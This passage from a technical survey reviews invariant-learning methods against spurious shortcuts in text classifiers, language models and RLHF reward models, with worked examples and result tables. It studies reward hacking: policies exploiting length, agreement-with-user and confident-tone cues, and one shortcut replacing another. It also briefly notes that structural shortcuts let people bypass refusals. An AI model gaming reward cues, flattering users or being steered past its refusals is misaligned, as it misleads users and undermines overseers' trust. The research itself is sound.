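XRM's groups worked nearly as well as the human labels on both datasets, but average accuracy on MultiNLI was 75.8%, compared with 82.1% for ERM. The result on CivilComments also depended on the training method used with the groups. When Pezeshki and colleagues cut all the groups to equal size instead of using Group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 44.6% with XRM's groups and 71.1% with human ones. Mislabeled comments may partly explain this gap, since the twins will tend to "misclassify" them, and they then make up a larger share of a small group.

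### Two worlds with the same pooled data

EIIL and XRM both assume that the feature a model learns most easily is the shortcut. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Its example has two binary features, X₁ and X₂, and two environments of equal size. The stable feature is X₁ in world A and X₂ in world B. The two features' errors are independent.

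| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ matches the label in each environment | 75% / 75% | 80% / 70% |
| X₂ matches the label in each environment | 80% / 90% | 85% / 85% |
| X₁ matches the label in the pooled data | 75% | 75% |
| X₂ matches the label in the pooled data | 85% | 85% |

World A is the worked example for IRMv1. In the pooled data of either world, both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only X₁ does in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. The two pooled datasets have the same distribution, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however many examples it is given.

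If the unstable feature later matches the label only 10% of the time, a classifier that uses X₁ is right 75% of the time in world A and 10% in world B. One that uses X₂ is right 10% of the time in world A and 85% in world B. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that any pooled distribution containing a spurious feature could also have come from another data-generating process in which some of the spurious features are invariant.

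They built both worlds with coloured digits, where X₁ is shape and X₂ is colour.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL fails when colour is the stable feature because its reference model learns colour, the better predictor, and the split then makes colour look unstable. Pezeshki and colleagues found the same weakness in XRM, which scored 71% when shape was stable and 57% when colour was, compared with 37% and 85% for ERM. They recommend XRM for problems where the stable feature is the harder one to learn. This is often true of text, such as when a model must compare a premise with a hypothesis instead of relying on the word "not". But in sentiment analysis, the stable feature may be a simple word such as "amazing".

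### What extra information is enough

The two worlds become distinguishable if each example comes with a suitable piece of metadata M. If the two environments come from different years, for instance, splitting the pooled data by date shows which feature changed. Lin and colleagues propose a method, ZIN, that learns the split from M. A function ρ(M) assigns each example to K environments, in whole or in part, and training solves

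minimise over w and Φ the maximum over ρ and w₁, …, w_K of R(w, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ)].

R is the ordinary loss and Rₖ is the loss in environment k. The term in brackets measures how much a separate classifier wₖ would improve on the shared classifier w in that environment. ZIN finds the split that makes this improvement largest and trains the model to keep it small.

Under some further assumptions, ZIN finds the invariant features if two conditions on M hold. Let H(Y | ·) be the lowest achievable loss when predicting the label Y from the given information.

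- For the invariant features X_v, no split based on M may help: H(Y | X_v, ρ(M)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ.
- For each spurious feature X_s, some split must help: H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(M)) is above a fixed positive amount for some ρ.

Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are also necessary. The method discards invariant features if the first condition fails and keeps spurious ones if the second fails. M must therefore have no direct causal link with the label in either direction. For example, M could be a date, but not the identity of a strict annotator, because the annotator's strictness affects the label.

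Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on simulated data, house prices, images and satellite measurements, but not on text. In one simulation, where the shortcut's reliability changed over time, ZIN's worst accuracy across the test environments was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. In a land cover classification task with Africa as the test region, splitting by location gave 66.1% accuracy and splitting by climate gave 62.5%. The researchers say the climate split did worse because climate itself helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

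### Splits that hide the true signal

The most obviously harmful way to split data into environments is by the label itself, and this kind of split made the WILDS groups unsuitable for IRM. Splitting on a consequence of the label does similar damage but is harder to notice. Suppose that 75% of comments with a certain phrase are toxic, and that moderators remove 80% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones. Among comments with the phrase, 96% of those removed are toxic, but only 40% of those that remain are. If we use removal to define the environments, the phrase's link to toxicity looks highly unstable even though its meaning is stable.

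Lin and colleagues show that a split computed from the texts and labels can violate their first condition in the same way. EIIL, for example, can violate this condition because it can assign each training example to an environment separately.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, give two requirements for inferred groups. Label proportions must be the same in every group, and how well each spurious feature predicts the label must differ between groups. EIIL's groups on MultiNLI violated the first requirement, since the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. If a phrase's frequency within each of these labels is the same in both groups, the odds of the first label given that phrase are about 17 times higher in the first group than in the second.

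The second requirement can fail when there are several shortcuts. Suppose one shortcut matches the label 90% of the time and another 80%, with independent errors, and the reference model follows the stronger one. Splitting the examples by whether the model is right produces one group where the stronger shortcut always matches the label and another where it never does. The weaker shortcut still matches the label 80% of the time in both groups, so an invariant learner keeps it.

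Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, SCILL, which divides the examples by the reference model's score until the score no longer predicts the label within any group. It then weights the examples to equalise the label proportions. They trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, where word overlap is misleading. With the IRM penalty, SCILL reached 69.1% on HANS, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was 82.8%, compared with 84.1% for ERM. Without the weights, SCILL scored only 64.3% on HANS, and adding the weights to EIIL did not help.

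The reference model in this experiment used hand-crafted syntactic features, much like the bias-only models in the controlled tests. Chen and colleagues therefore specified what counts as a shortcut themselves, since this could not be learned from the pooled data.

### Language models that propose the groups

Language models may be able to supply some of that knowledge. Lopez-Paz observes that people still choose most environments, and suggests letting a language model propose them. For images, *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) already uses a model and text descriptions to label spurious attributes, then forms groups from those labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) avoids group labels in a different way, and reports better results on MultiNLI than retraining the last layer with group labels (DFR).

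In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system for text, a language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false. UNMASK keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, then rewrites texts to test whether a trained classifier relies on them. Each remaining pattern divides the data into groups by label and whether the pattern is present.

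On CivilComments, the system found ten patterns. Six contained identity terms, and together these six covered all of the benchmark's eight identities except male and female. Ravuru and Srivastava used the resulting groups to retrain the last layer of BERT, and compared these groups with groups from simpler methods.

| Source of the groups | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 92.6% | 59.0% |
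| Single words most associated with a label | 90.4% | 64.8% |
| The same method with statistical filtering | 90.5% | 68.2% |
| Language model's proposals, unfiltered | 89.7% | 65.1% |
| UNMASK | 91.0% | 71.8% |

An earlier study reached 70.1% with human group labels. A purely statistical search did worse because the ten words most associated with a label were all insults, with no identity terms among them. Insults are real evidence of toxicity, so using them to define groups treats part of the true signal as a shortcut.

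The rewriting test gives some protection against this mistake. The statistical filter accepted ten word patterns from each of two sets of film reviews, although sentiment words are legitimate evidence. Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test, and none passed the test for reliance. These results come from a single run with one model.

UNMASK's groups did not help every training method. On HANS, retraining the last layer was no better than ERM, while a method that combines the classifier with a bias-only model during training raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. On CivilComments, a simpler version of that method scored 66.0% with UNMASK's groups and 69.3% with groups based on single words. With UNMASK's groups, it was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities but missed more of the toxic ones. UNMASK also cannot find shortcuts that are hard to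 express as a simple rule about the text, such as topic or writing style.

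## Invariance in language models and reward models

The classifiers discussed so far each learn one task from labelled text, often starting from a pretrained language model. Researchers have also tried to build invariance into the language model itself and into the reward models used in its later training.

### Continued pretraining with one head per environment

Models such as BERT learn by filling in words that the training procedure hides. The hidden word plays the role of the label Y, and the surrounding text is the input X. Pretraining text comes from sources as different as encyclopedias and film subtitles, so it already contains environments. Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, adapt IRM games to this setting. The main body of the network is the shared representation Φ, and each of the n environments has its own output head wₑ, which scores every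 word in the vocabulary. As in the original game, the prediction uses the average:

ŷ = softmax((1/n) Σₑ wₑ(Φ(x))).

Training cycles through the environments, and each gradient step uses a batch of text from one environment to update only Φ and that environment's head. The loss stays the same, and the extra overhead is negligible.

This update rule may change less than it seems to. The loss depends on the heads only through their average. With linear heads and plain gradient descent, that average moves exactly as a single head would on the same batches, but with a learning rate n² times smaller. It can therefore settle near the best classifier for the pooled data while the individual heads move apart. Peyrard and colleagues found that the heads moved apart during training. The equivalence is not exact for their models, whose heads contain a nonlinear layer, but it makes their ensemble baseline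 especially useful. The ensemble has the same heads and alternates between environments in the same way, but updates every head on every batch.

They continued the training of DistilBERT and RoBERTa in three experiments. The first used 60,000 clean Wikipedia articles as one environment and 60,000 articles with their HTML code as the other, and tested the models on clean text. The measure was *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better. Ordinary continued training lowered DistilBERT's perplexity from 14.43 to 4.71, whereas invariant training lowered it to 4.43. RoBERTa's perplexity fell from 6.71 to 3.93 with ordinary training and to 3.66 with invariant training. The improvement over ordinary training was consistent but small compared with the effect of continued training itself.

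The second experiment targeted gender bias. One environment was ordinary Wikipedia text, and the other was similar text with the gendered words swapped, so that "he" became "she" and "actress" became "actor". The researchers then hid gendered words in test sentences and compared the model's scores for the female and male versions, s_f and s_m:

bias = 1 − H(s_f / (s_f + s_m)),

where H is the entropy in bits. The bias is 0 if the model gives both words the same score and 1 if it is certain of one. Before this training it averaged 0.39 for DistilBERT, which corresponds to a preference of about 85 to 15, and 0.46 for RoBERTa. The table shows the bias after training when the swapped environment was a quarter of the size of the original one and when the two were equally large.

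| Training | DistilBERT, quarter / equal | RoBERTa, quarter / equal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.372 / 0.308 | 0.317 / 0.259 |
| Ensemble | 0.322 / 0.315 | 0.291 / 0.271 |
| Invariant | 0.309 / 0.309 | 0.290 / 0.267 |

Ordinary training needs a balanced dataset to cancel the bias, but invariant training does nearly as well with a small swapped environment. It therefore requires rewriting less text, and it did not raise perplexity. However, both invariant training and the ensemble alternate between environments, so the small environment gets as many batches as the large one. With the quarter-size environment, the ensemble achieved 0.050 of the 0.063 reduction for DistilBERT and 0.026 of the 0.027 for RoBERTa. Most of the gain there probably comes from weighting the environments equally, much as balanced sampling explained IRM's gain on CivilComments.

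The third experiment used the Pile, a large corpus of text from 20 sources, with 11 sources for training and the rest for testing. The table gives results for DistilBERT. GLUE is a collection of language understanding tasks, scored here by the average result.

| Training | Perplexity, training sources | Perplexity, new sources | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.02 | 31.52 | 72.12 |
| Ensemble | 22.31 | 32.80 | 72.34 |
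| Invariant | 20.25 | 30.32 | 72.45 |

Perplexity fell by 22% on the training sources but by only 4% on new ones, and the GLUE score barely changed. An invariance constraint normally lowers accuracy somewhat on familiar data and improves results elsewhere, so this pattern looks more like a general improvement in training. Peyrard and colleagues acknowledge the small gain on GLUE and suggest that the Pile's sources are not the best environments for those tasks.

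Such sources may also be too easy to tell apart. If Φ(X) reveals which source E a text came from, knowing E adds no further information, so the condition Y ⊥ E | Φ(X) holds automatically and Φ can keep any shortcut that works in one source. In a further experiment with English and Farsi Wikipedia as environments, perplexity fell from 14.56 to 6.44, although the languages share almost no vocabulary. Peyrard and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to recognise each language and treat it separately.

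### Stereotypes that return during fine-tuning

*Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning a debiased model for a task such as sentiment classification can bring stereotypes back, or even strengthen them. The task data may contain the same correlations, and ordinary fine-tuning does not discourage the model from learning them. An earlier short paper from the same group, *Debiasing Intrinsic Bias and Application Bias Jointly via Invariant Risk Minimization* (Mao, Yu and colleagues), describes this as a gap between the bias in the pretrained model and the bias in its application.

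Causal-Debias combines debiasing with fine-tuning. It uses causal interventions and IRM to constrain the model from relying on demographic shortcuts as it learns the task. For example, suppose most training reviews that mention "she" are negative. Replacing "she" with "he" and keeping the labels creates a second set of reviews in which the pronoun's link to sentiment has changed, so IRM can discourage the model from relying on the pronoun.

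The constraint covers only the stereotypes that the interventions vary, and it must be reapplied for each new task. The survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that the method could also work during pretraining, but calls invariant learning for language models underexplored.

### Reward models as text classifiers

Many chatbots learn from human preferences in two stages. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

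σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is the logistic function. The language model then learns by reinforcement learning to write answers with high scores. This procedure is known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

A reward model is a text classifier trained on pairs of answers, and it can learn shortcuts like any other classifier. If people often prefer the longer answer because it contains more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. It may also learn to reward agreement with the user or a confident tone. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if an edit that keeps the meaning can reverse its preference.

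Shortcuts do more damage here than in an ordinary classifier, because the language model learns to produce them. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The best policy under this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose an irrelevant phrase adds 0.1 to an answer's score and β is 0.02. At the optimum, the phrase multiplies the odds of that answer against an otherwise equally likely and equally good one by e⁵, or about 150. A cue that hardly affects the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons can therefore appear in most of the answers people later see.

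### Penalties on a named cue

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply Veitch and colleagues' counterfactual invariance to reward models. It is hard to produce the same answer at half its length, so they penalise differences between distributions of rewards instead of comparing matched answers. They sort the answers into bins by length, or by another cue Z, and sum the maximum mean discrepancy between the rewards over every pair of bins. The marginal version compares all answers together, and the conditional version compares chosen and rejected answers separately.

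In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20%. They then trained Llama-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, using each kind of reward model. They sampled 50 answers for each test prompt.

| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 answers contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
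| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

Wang and colleagues derive the marginal condition from their causal graph, but the conditional one worked much better. The label determined where the cue appeared, as in the anti-causal tasks on product reviews, so the conditional penalty matched this structure.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. If each answer independently had a 99.8% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it 92.67% of the time, compared with 19.78% of the time if the chance were 96.8%. The large fall in the table could therefore reflect a small change in how often the model used the phrase. The paper's text also describes the measure differently, as whether any of the 50 answers contained the phrase. The users in these prompts suggested the correct answer, so agreeing with them was not in itself a mistake.

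Wang and colleagues report their length results as curves instead of summary numbers. Reward models with a stronger penalty ranked shorter answers higher, and policies trained with either version had higher win rates than policies trained with a simple length penalty.

They also used the method on sentiment classification, which allows a direct comparison with earlier sections. They selected training reviews so that every positive one involved a particular concept, such as food, and trained Llama-3 8B to answer "positive" or "negative". The table averages their results over three concepts per dataset. Each cell gives accuracy on reviews that contain the concept, followed by the average size of the bias, which is zero if the concept does not affect the prediction.

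| Reviews | Ordinary | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% / 13.9 | 97.7% / 3.8 | 98.6% / 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% / 18.2 | 88.0% / 11.7 | 57.6% / 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% / 9.9 | 65.3% / 2.3 | 82.4% / 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced the bias most on all three datasets, but on IMDB it brought accuracy close to guessing. The marginal penalty was more accurate than the conditional one on IMDB but less accurate on Amazon. Neither penalty was reliably better, and a user would need unbiased validation data to choose between them.

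### Reward models that do not name the shortcut

A penalty on length requires knowing that length is a problem. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* with a method called CausalRM, which divides the features of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. An information bottleneck limits what the first part can contain. Another network is trained to predict human preferences from the second part, while a gradient reversal layer trains the features to make this prediction fail. A further loss term encourages the two parts together to retain the original features.

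To test it, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If the additions were independent, then when only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. A reward model trained on clean data agreed with human choices only about 71% of the time, so in those pairs the phrase predicted the preferred answer much better than the content did. In the test data, they added the phrase to either answer with 30% probability.

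| Reward model | Accuracy with the phrase | Change from clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| InfoRM, a bottleneck alone | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 |

A model that preferred the answer with the phrase whenever only one answer had it, and was otherwise as accurate as before, would score about 62%. The ordinary reward model, built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, scored slightly lower.

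It is less clear why CausalRM succeeds. Its objective uses no environments. A phrase that predicts human choices is useful to the part that computes the reward, and the adversary pushes it out of the other part, so the objective seems to favour putting this shortcut in the wrong part. Lin and colleagues' example of two worlds with the same pooled data shows that no objective of this kind can work in every case. The bottleneck seems to account for much of the result, since InfoRM already avoids most of the loss. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) also trains on features that it isolates as free of bias, and proves that such features can be isolated under certain assumptions.

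CausalRM also improved reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On problems like those in training, 74.0% of final answers were correct with CausalRM, compared with 67.8% with the ordinary reward model and 48.0% with InfoRM. InfoRM had predicted preferences almost as well as the ordinary model (66.1% against 67.9%), so a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs of answers was a poor guide to the results once a language model began to optimise the reward.

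### Equal returns across groups of prompts

Another approach leaves the reward model alone and constrains the language model that learns from it. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, start from the observation that reinforcement learning tends to collect easy rewards and neglect difficult prompts. Their method combines ideas from EIIL and V-REx. A classifier divides the training examples into two groups so as to make the difference in average return as large as possible. The language model then maximises

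average return − λ Var(R₁, R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the average returns of the groups. The two steps alternate, because the model's answers change throughout training. A second component relaxes the penalty for moving away from the reference model on the harder examples, which gives the model more freedom to improve there.

Zheng and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and compared its answers with those of a model trained by standard RLHF. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

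| Version | Harmful requests | Requests for help | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
| Without the variance penalty | +1.0 | +3.9 | +4.9 |
| Without the relaxed constraint | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |

Human judges gave the full method similar margins of 12.9, 17.7 and 16.9 points. Most of the improvement came from the variance penalty. Human judges also favored the full method over DPO, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model, but by only 4.0 points on harmful requests, compared with 17.1 on requests for help.

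These gains show better performance on neglected prompts, but not necessarily less reliance on shortcuts. If the reward model overvalues length, the language model can write longer answers in both groups while keeping the groups' returns equal. Like V-REx, the method also has difficulty when noise differs between groups. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rewards are more reliable in some contexts than in others, so equal returns may not mean equally good answers.

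### When one shortcut replaces another

Removing one shortcut can make a language model exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a simple length penalty, which subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
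|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty worked as intended, but the model's answers became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so testing only on those would not have revealed the problem. This is probably because shorter answers leave less room to express doubt, and reward models tend to favour confident answers.

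Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot detect this in general. They construct four cases with identical test data, in which the same correction succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, shifts the bias to another feature or removes something useful. Only the reference model differs between the cases, so even an evaluator who knew the true quality of every test answer could not tell them apart. An evaluator can distinguish them by measuring features of the answers that the language model gives after training, including features that the correction did not target. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias cleanly.

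Their experiment used a simple subtraction, not an invariance penalty, so it does not show that Wang and colleagues' method has the same side effect. A second result is more directly relevant to the marginal penalty. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a correction that had reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of prompts. When they compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a larger length bias than before. The KL-regularised optimum depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A marginal penalty, which compares rewards across all prompts together, can therefore be low while a bias that affects the optimum remains.

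### Shortcuts in larger language models

Fine-tuned models far larger than BERT can still rely on shortcuts, as Llama-3 8B did in sentiment classification and a seven-billion-parameter reward model did with the planted phrase. In both cases, the researchers had made the shortcut very reliable in the training data, which is also when ordinary training did worst in the controlled tests on smaller models. The results therefore show that broad pretraining does not prevent the problem, but they do not measure how often it occurs with ordinary data.

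The evidence on prompted models is more tentative. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area. For example, if most geography questions in the training data follow one grammatical pattern, a model may treat that pattern as a sign of geography whatever the words mean. The study also finds that people can exploit this reliance to bypass a model's refusals. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative because the researchers could not confirm that these models had trained on the data containing the correlation. The study also did not examine models that reason step by step.

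Varied training data can weaken a shortcut without any invariance penalty. Suppose a cue matches the label 90% of the time in one source and 50% of the time in nine others of the same size. It then matches 54% of the time in the pooled data. If the cue is the only feature, ordinary training gives it a weight of 2.20 on the logit scale using the first source and 0.16 using the pooled data. More data from the first source would not reduce the weight. A large model may also learn to recognise the first source and use the cue only there, which does no harm until that source changes.

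Fine-tuning can undo some of this benefit. The preference dataset that Zheng and colleagues used has 161,000 training examples, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. A shortcut may hold throughout a dataset that small even if it is unreliable in text as a whole.

### Varying the context of a question

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, acknowledges that the evidence that IRM is better than ERM "was limited". He gives two reasons: a label carries too little information to reveal which mechanism produced it, and the IRM objective is hard to optimise. He proposes looking for invariance in the answers of a trained language model instead, since a long answer can show the reasoning behind it. For example, a written explanation might show whether a model answered "waterbird" because of the bird or the water behind it, which the label alone does not show.

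The environments in this proposal are the contexts in which someone asks a question. The procedure has four steps, and an optional fifth:

1. Take a question, such as what could explain a patient's symptoms.
2. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors might change the answer. For the symptoms, these could be the viewpoints of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist.
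3. Have the model answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning.
4. Ask the model what is invariant across the answers, and give that as the final answer. If they have nothing in common, decline to answer.
5. Fine-tune the model on the question and the final answer.

Self-consistency, an existing technique, samples several answers to the same prompt and takes a majority vote. Lopez-Paz's procedure changes the prompt and keeps only what the answers share, even if that shared part was unlikely under each prompt. Repeated sampling tends to reproduce false statements that are common in the training data, but changing the perspective of the prompt may expose them.

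This is a sketch, and Lopez-Paz reports no experiments. He names several limits, including that one model's contexts are not independent sources and so cannot reveal an error that runs through its whole training corpus. If a model has a 20% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, and its errors in five contexts are independent, all five answers will be wrong only 0.03% of the time. If the error instead comes from the training data and appears in every context, all five will be wrong 20% of the time, and the procedure will present the mistake as invariant. Different models, retrieved documents or experiments could provide more independent checks.

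A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer, which would undermine the main advantage over labels. Choosing the contexts also remains difficult, because a shortcut may survive if there are too few, and what they have in common may be empty or trivial if there are too many. Moral and political questions may not have a single answer.

The procedure also differs from IRM because it has no labels at test time to rule out answers that are stable but wrong, so agreement between contexts is the only criterion. It is closer to a test of counterfactual invariance, which can show that an answer depends on its framing but not that a stable answer is correct.

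Lopez-Paz treats the *scaling hypothesis* as the main objection to his argument. It holds that, with enough data, the training set would contain every correlation in every environment, and ordinary training would learn which ones are reliable without an explicit principle of invariance. The example with ten sources shows how this could work, and the many text benchmarks on which IRM failed to beat ERM give the objection some support. He replies that the world keeps producing new environments, so a model in use will always encounter some data unlike its training data. The strength of this reply depends on how much new environments differ from old ones, which no amount of past data can show. In RLHF, at least, the difference can be large, because training moves the language model towards answers unlike those that people compared.
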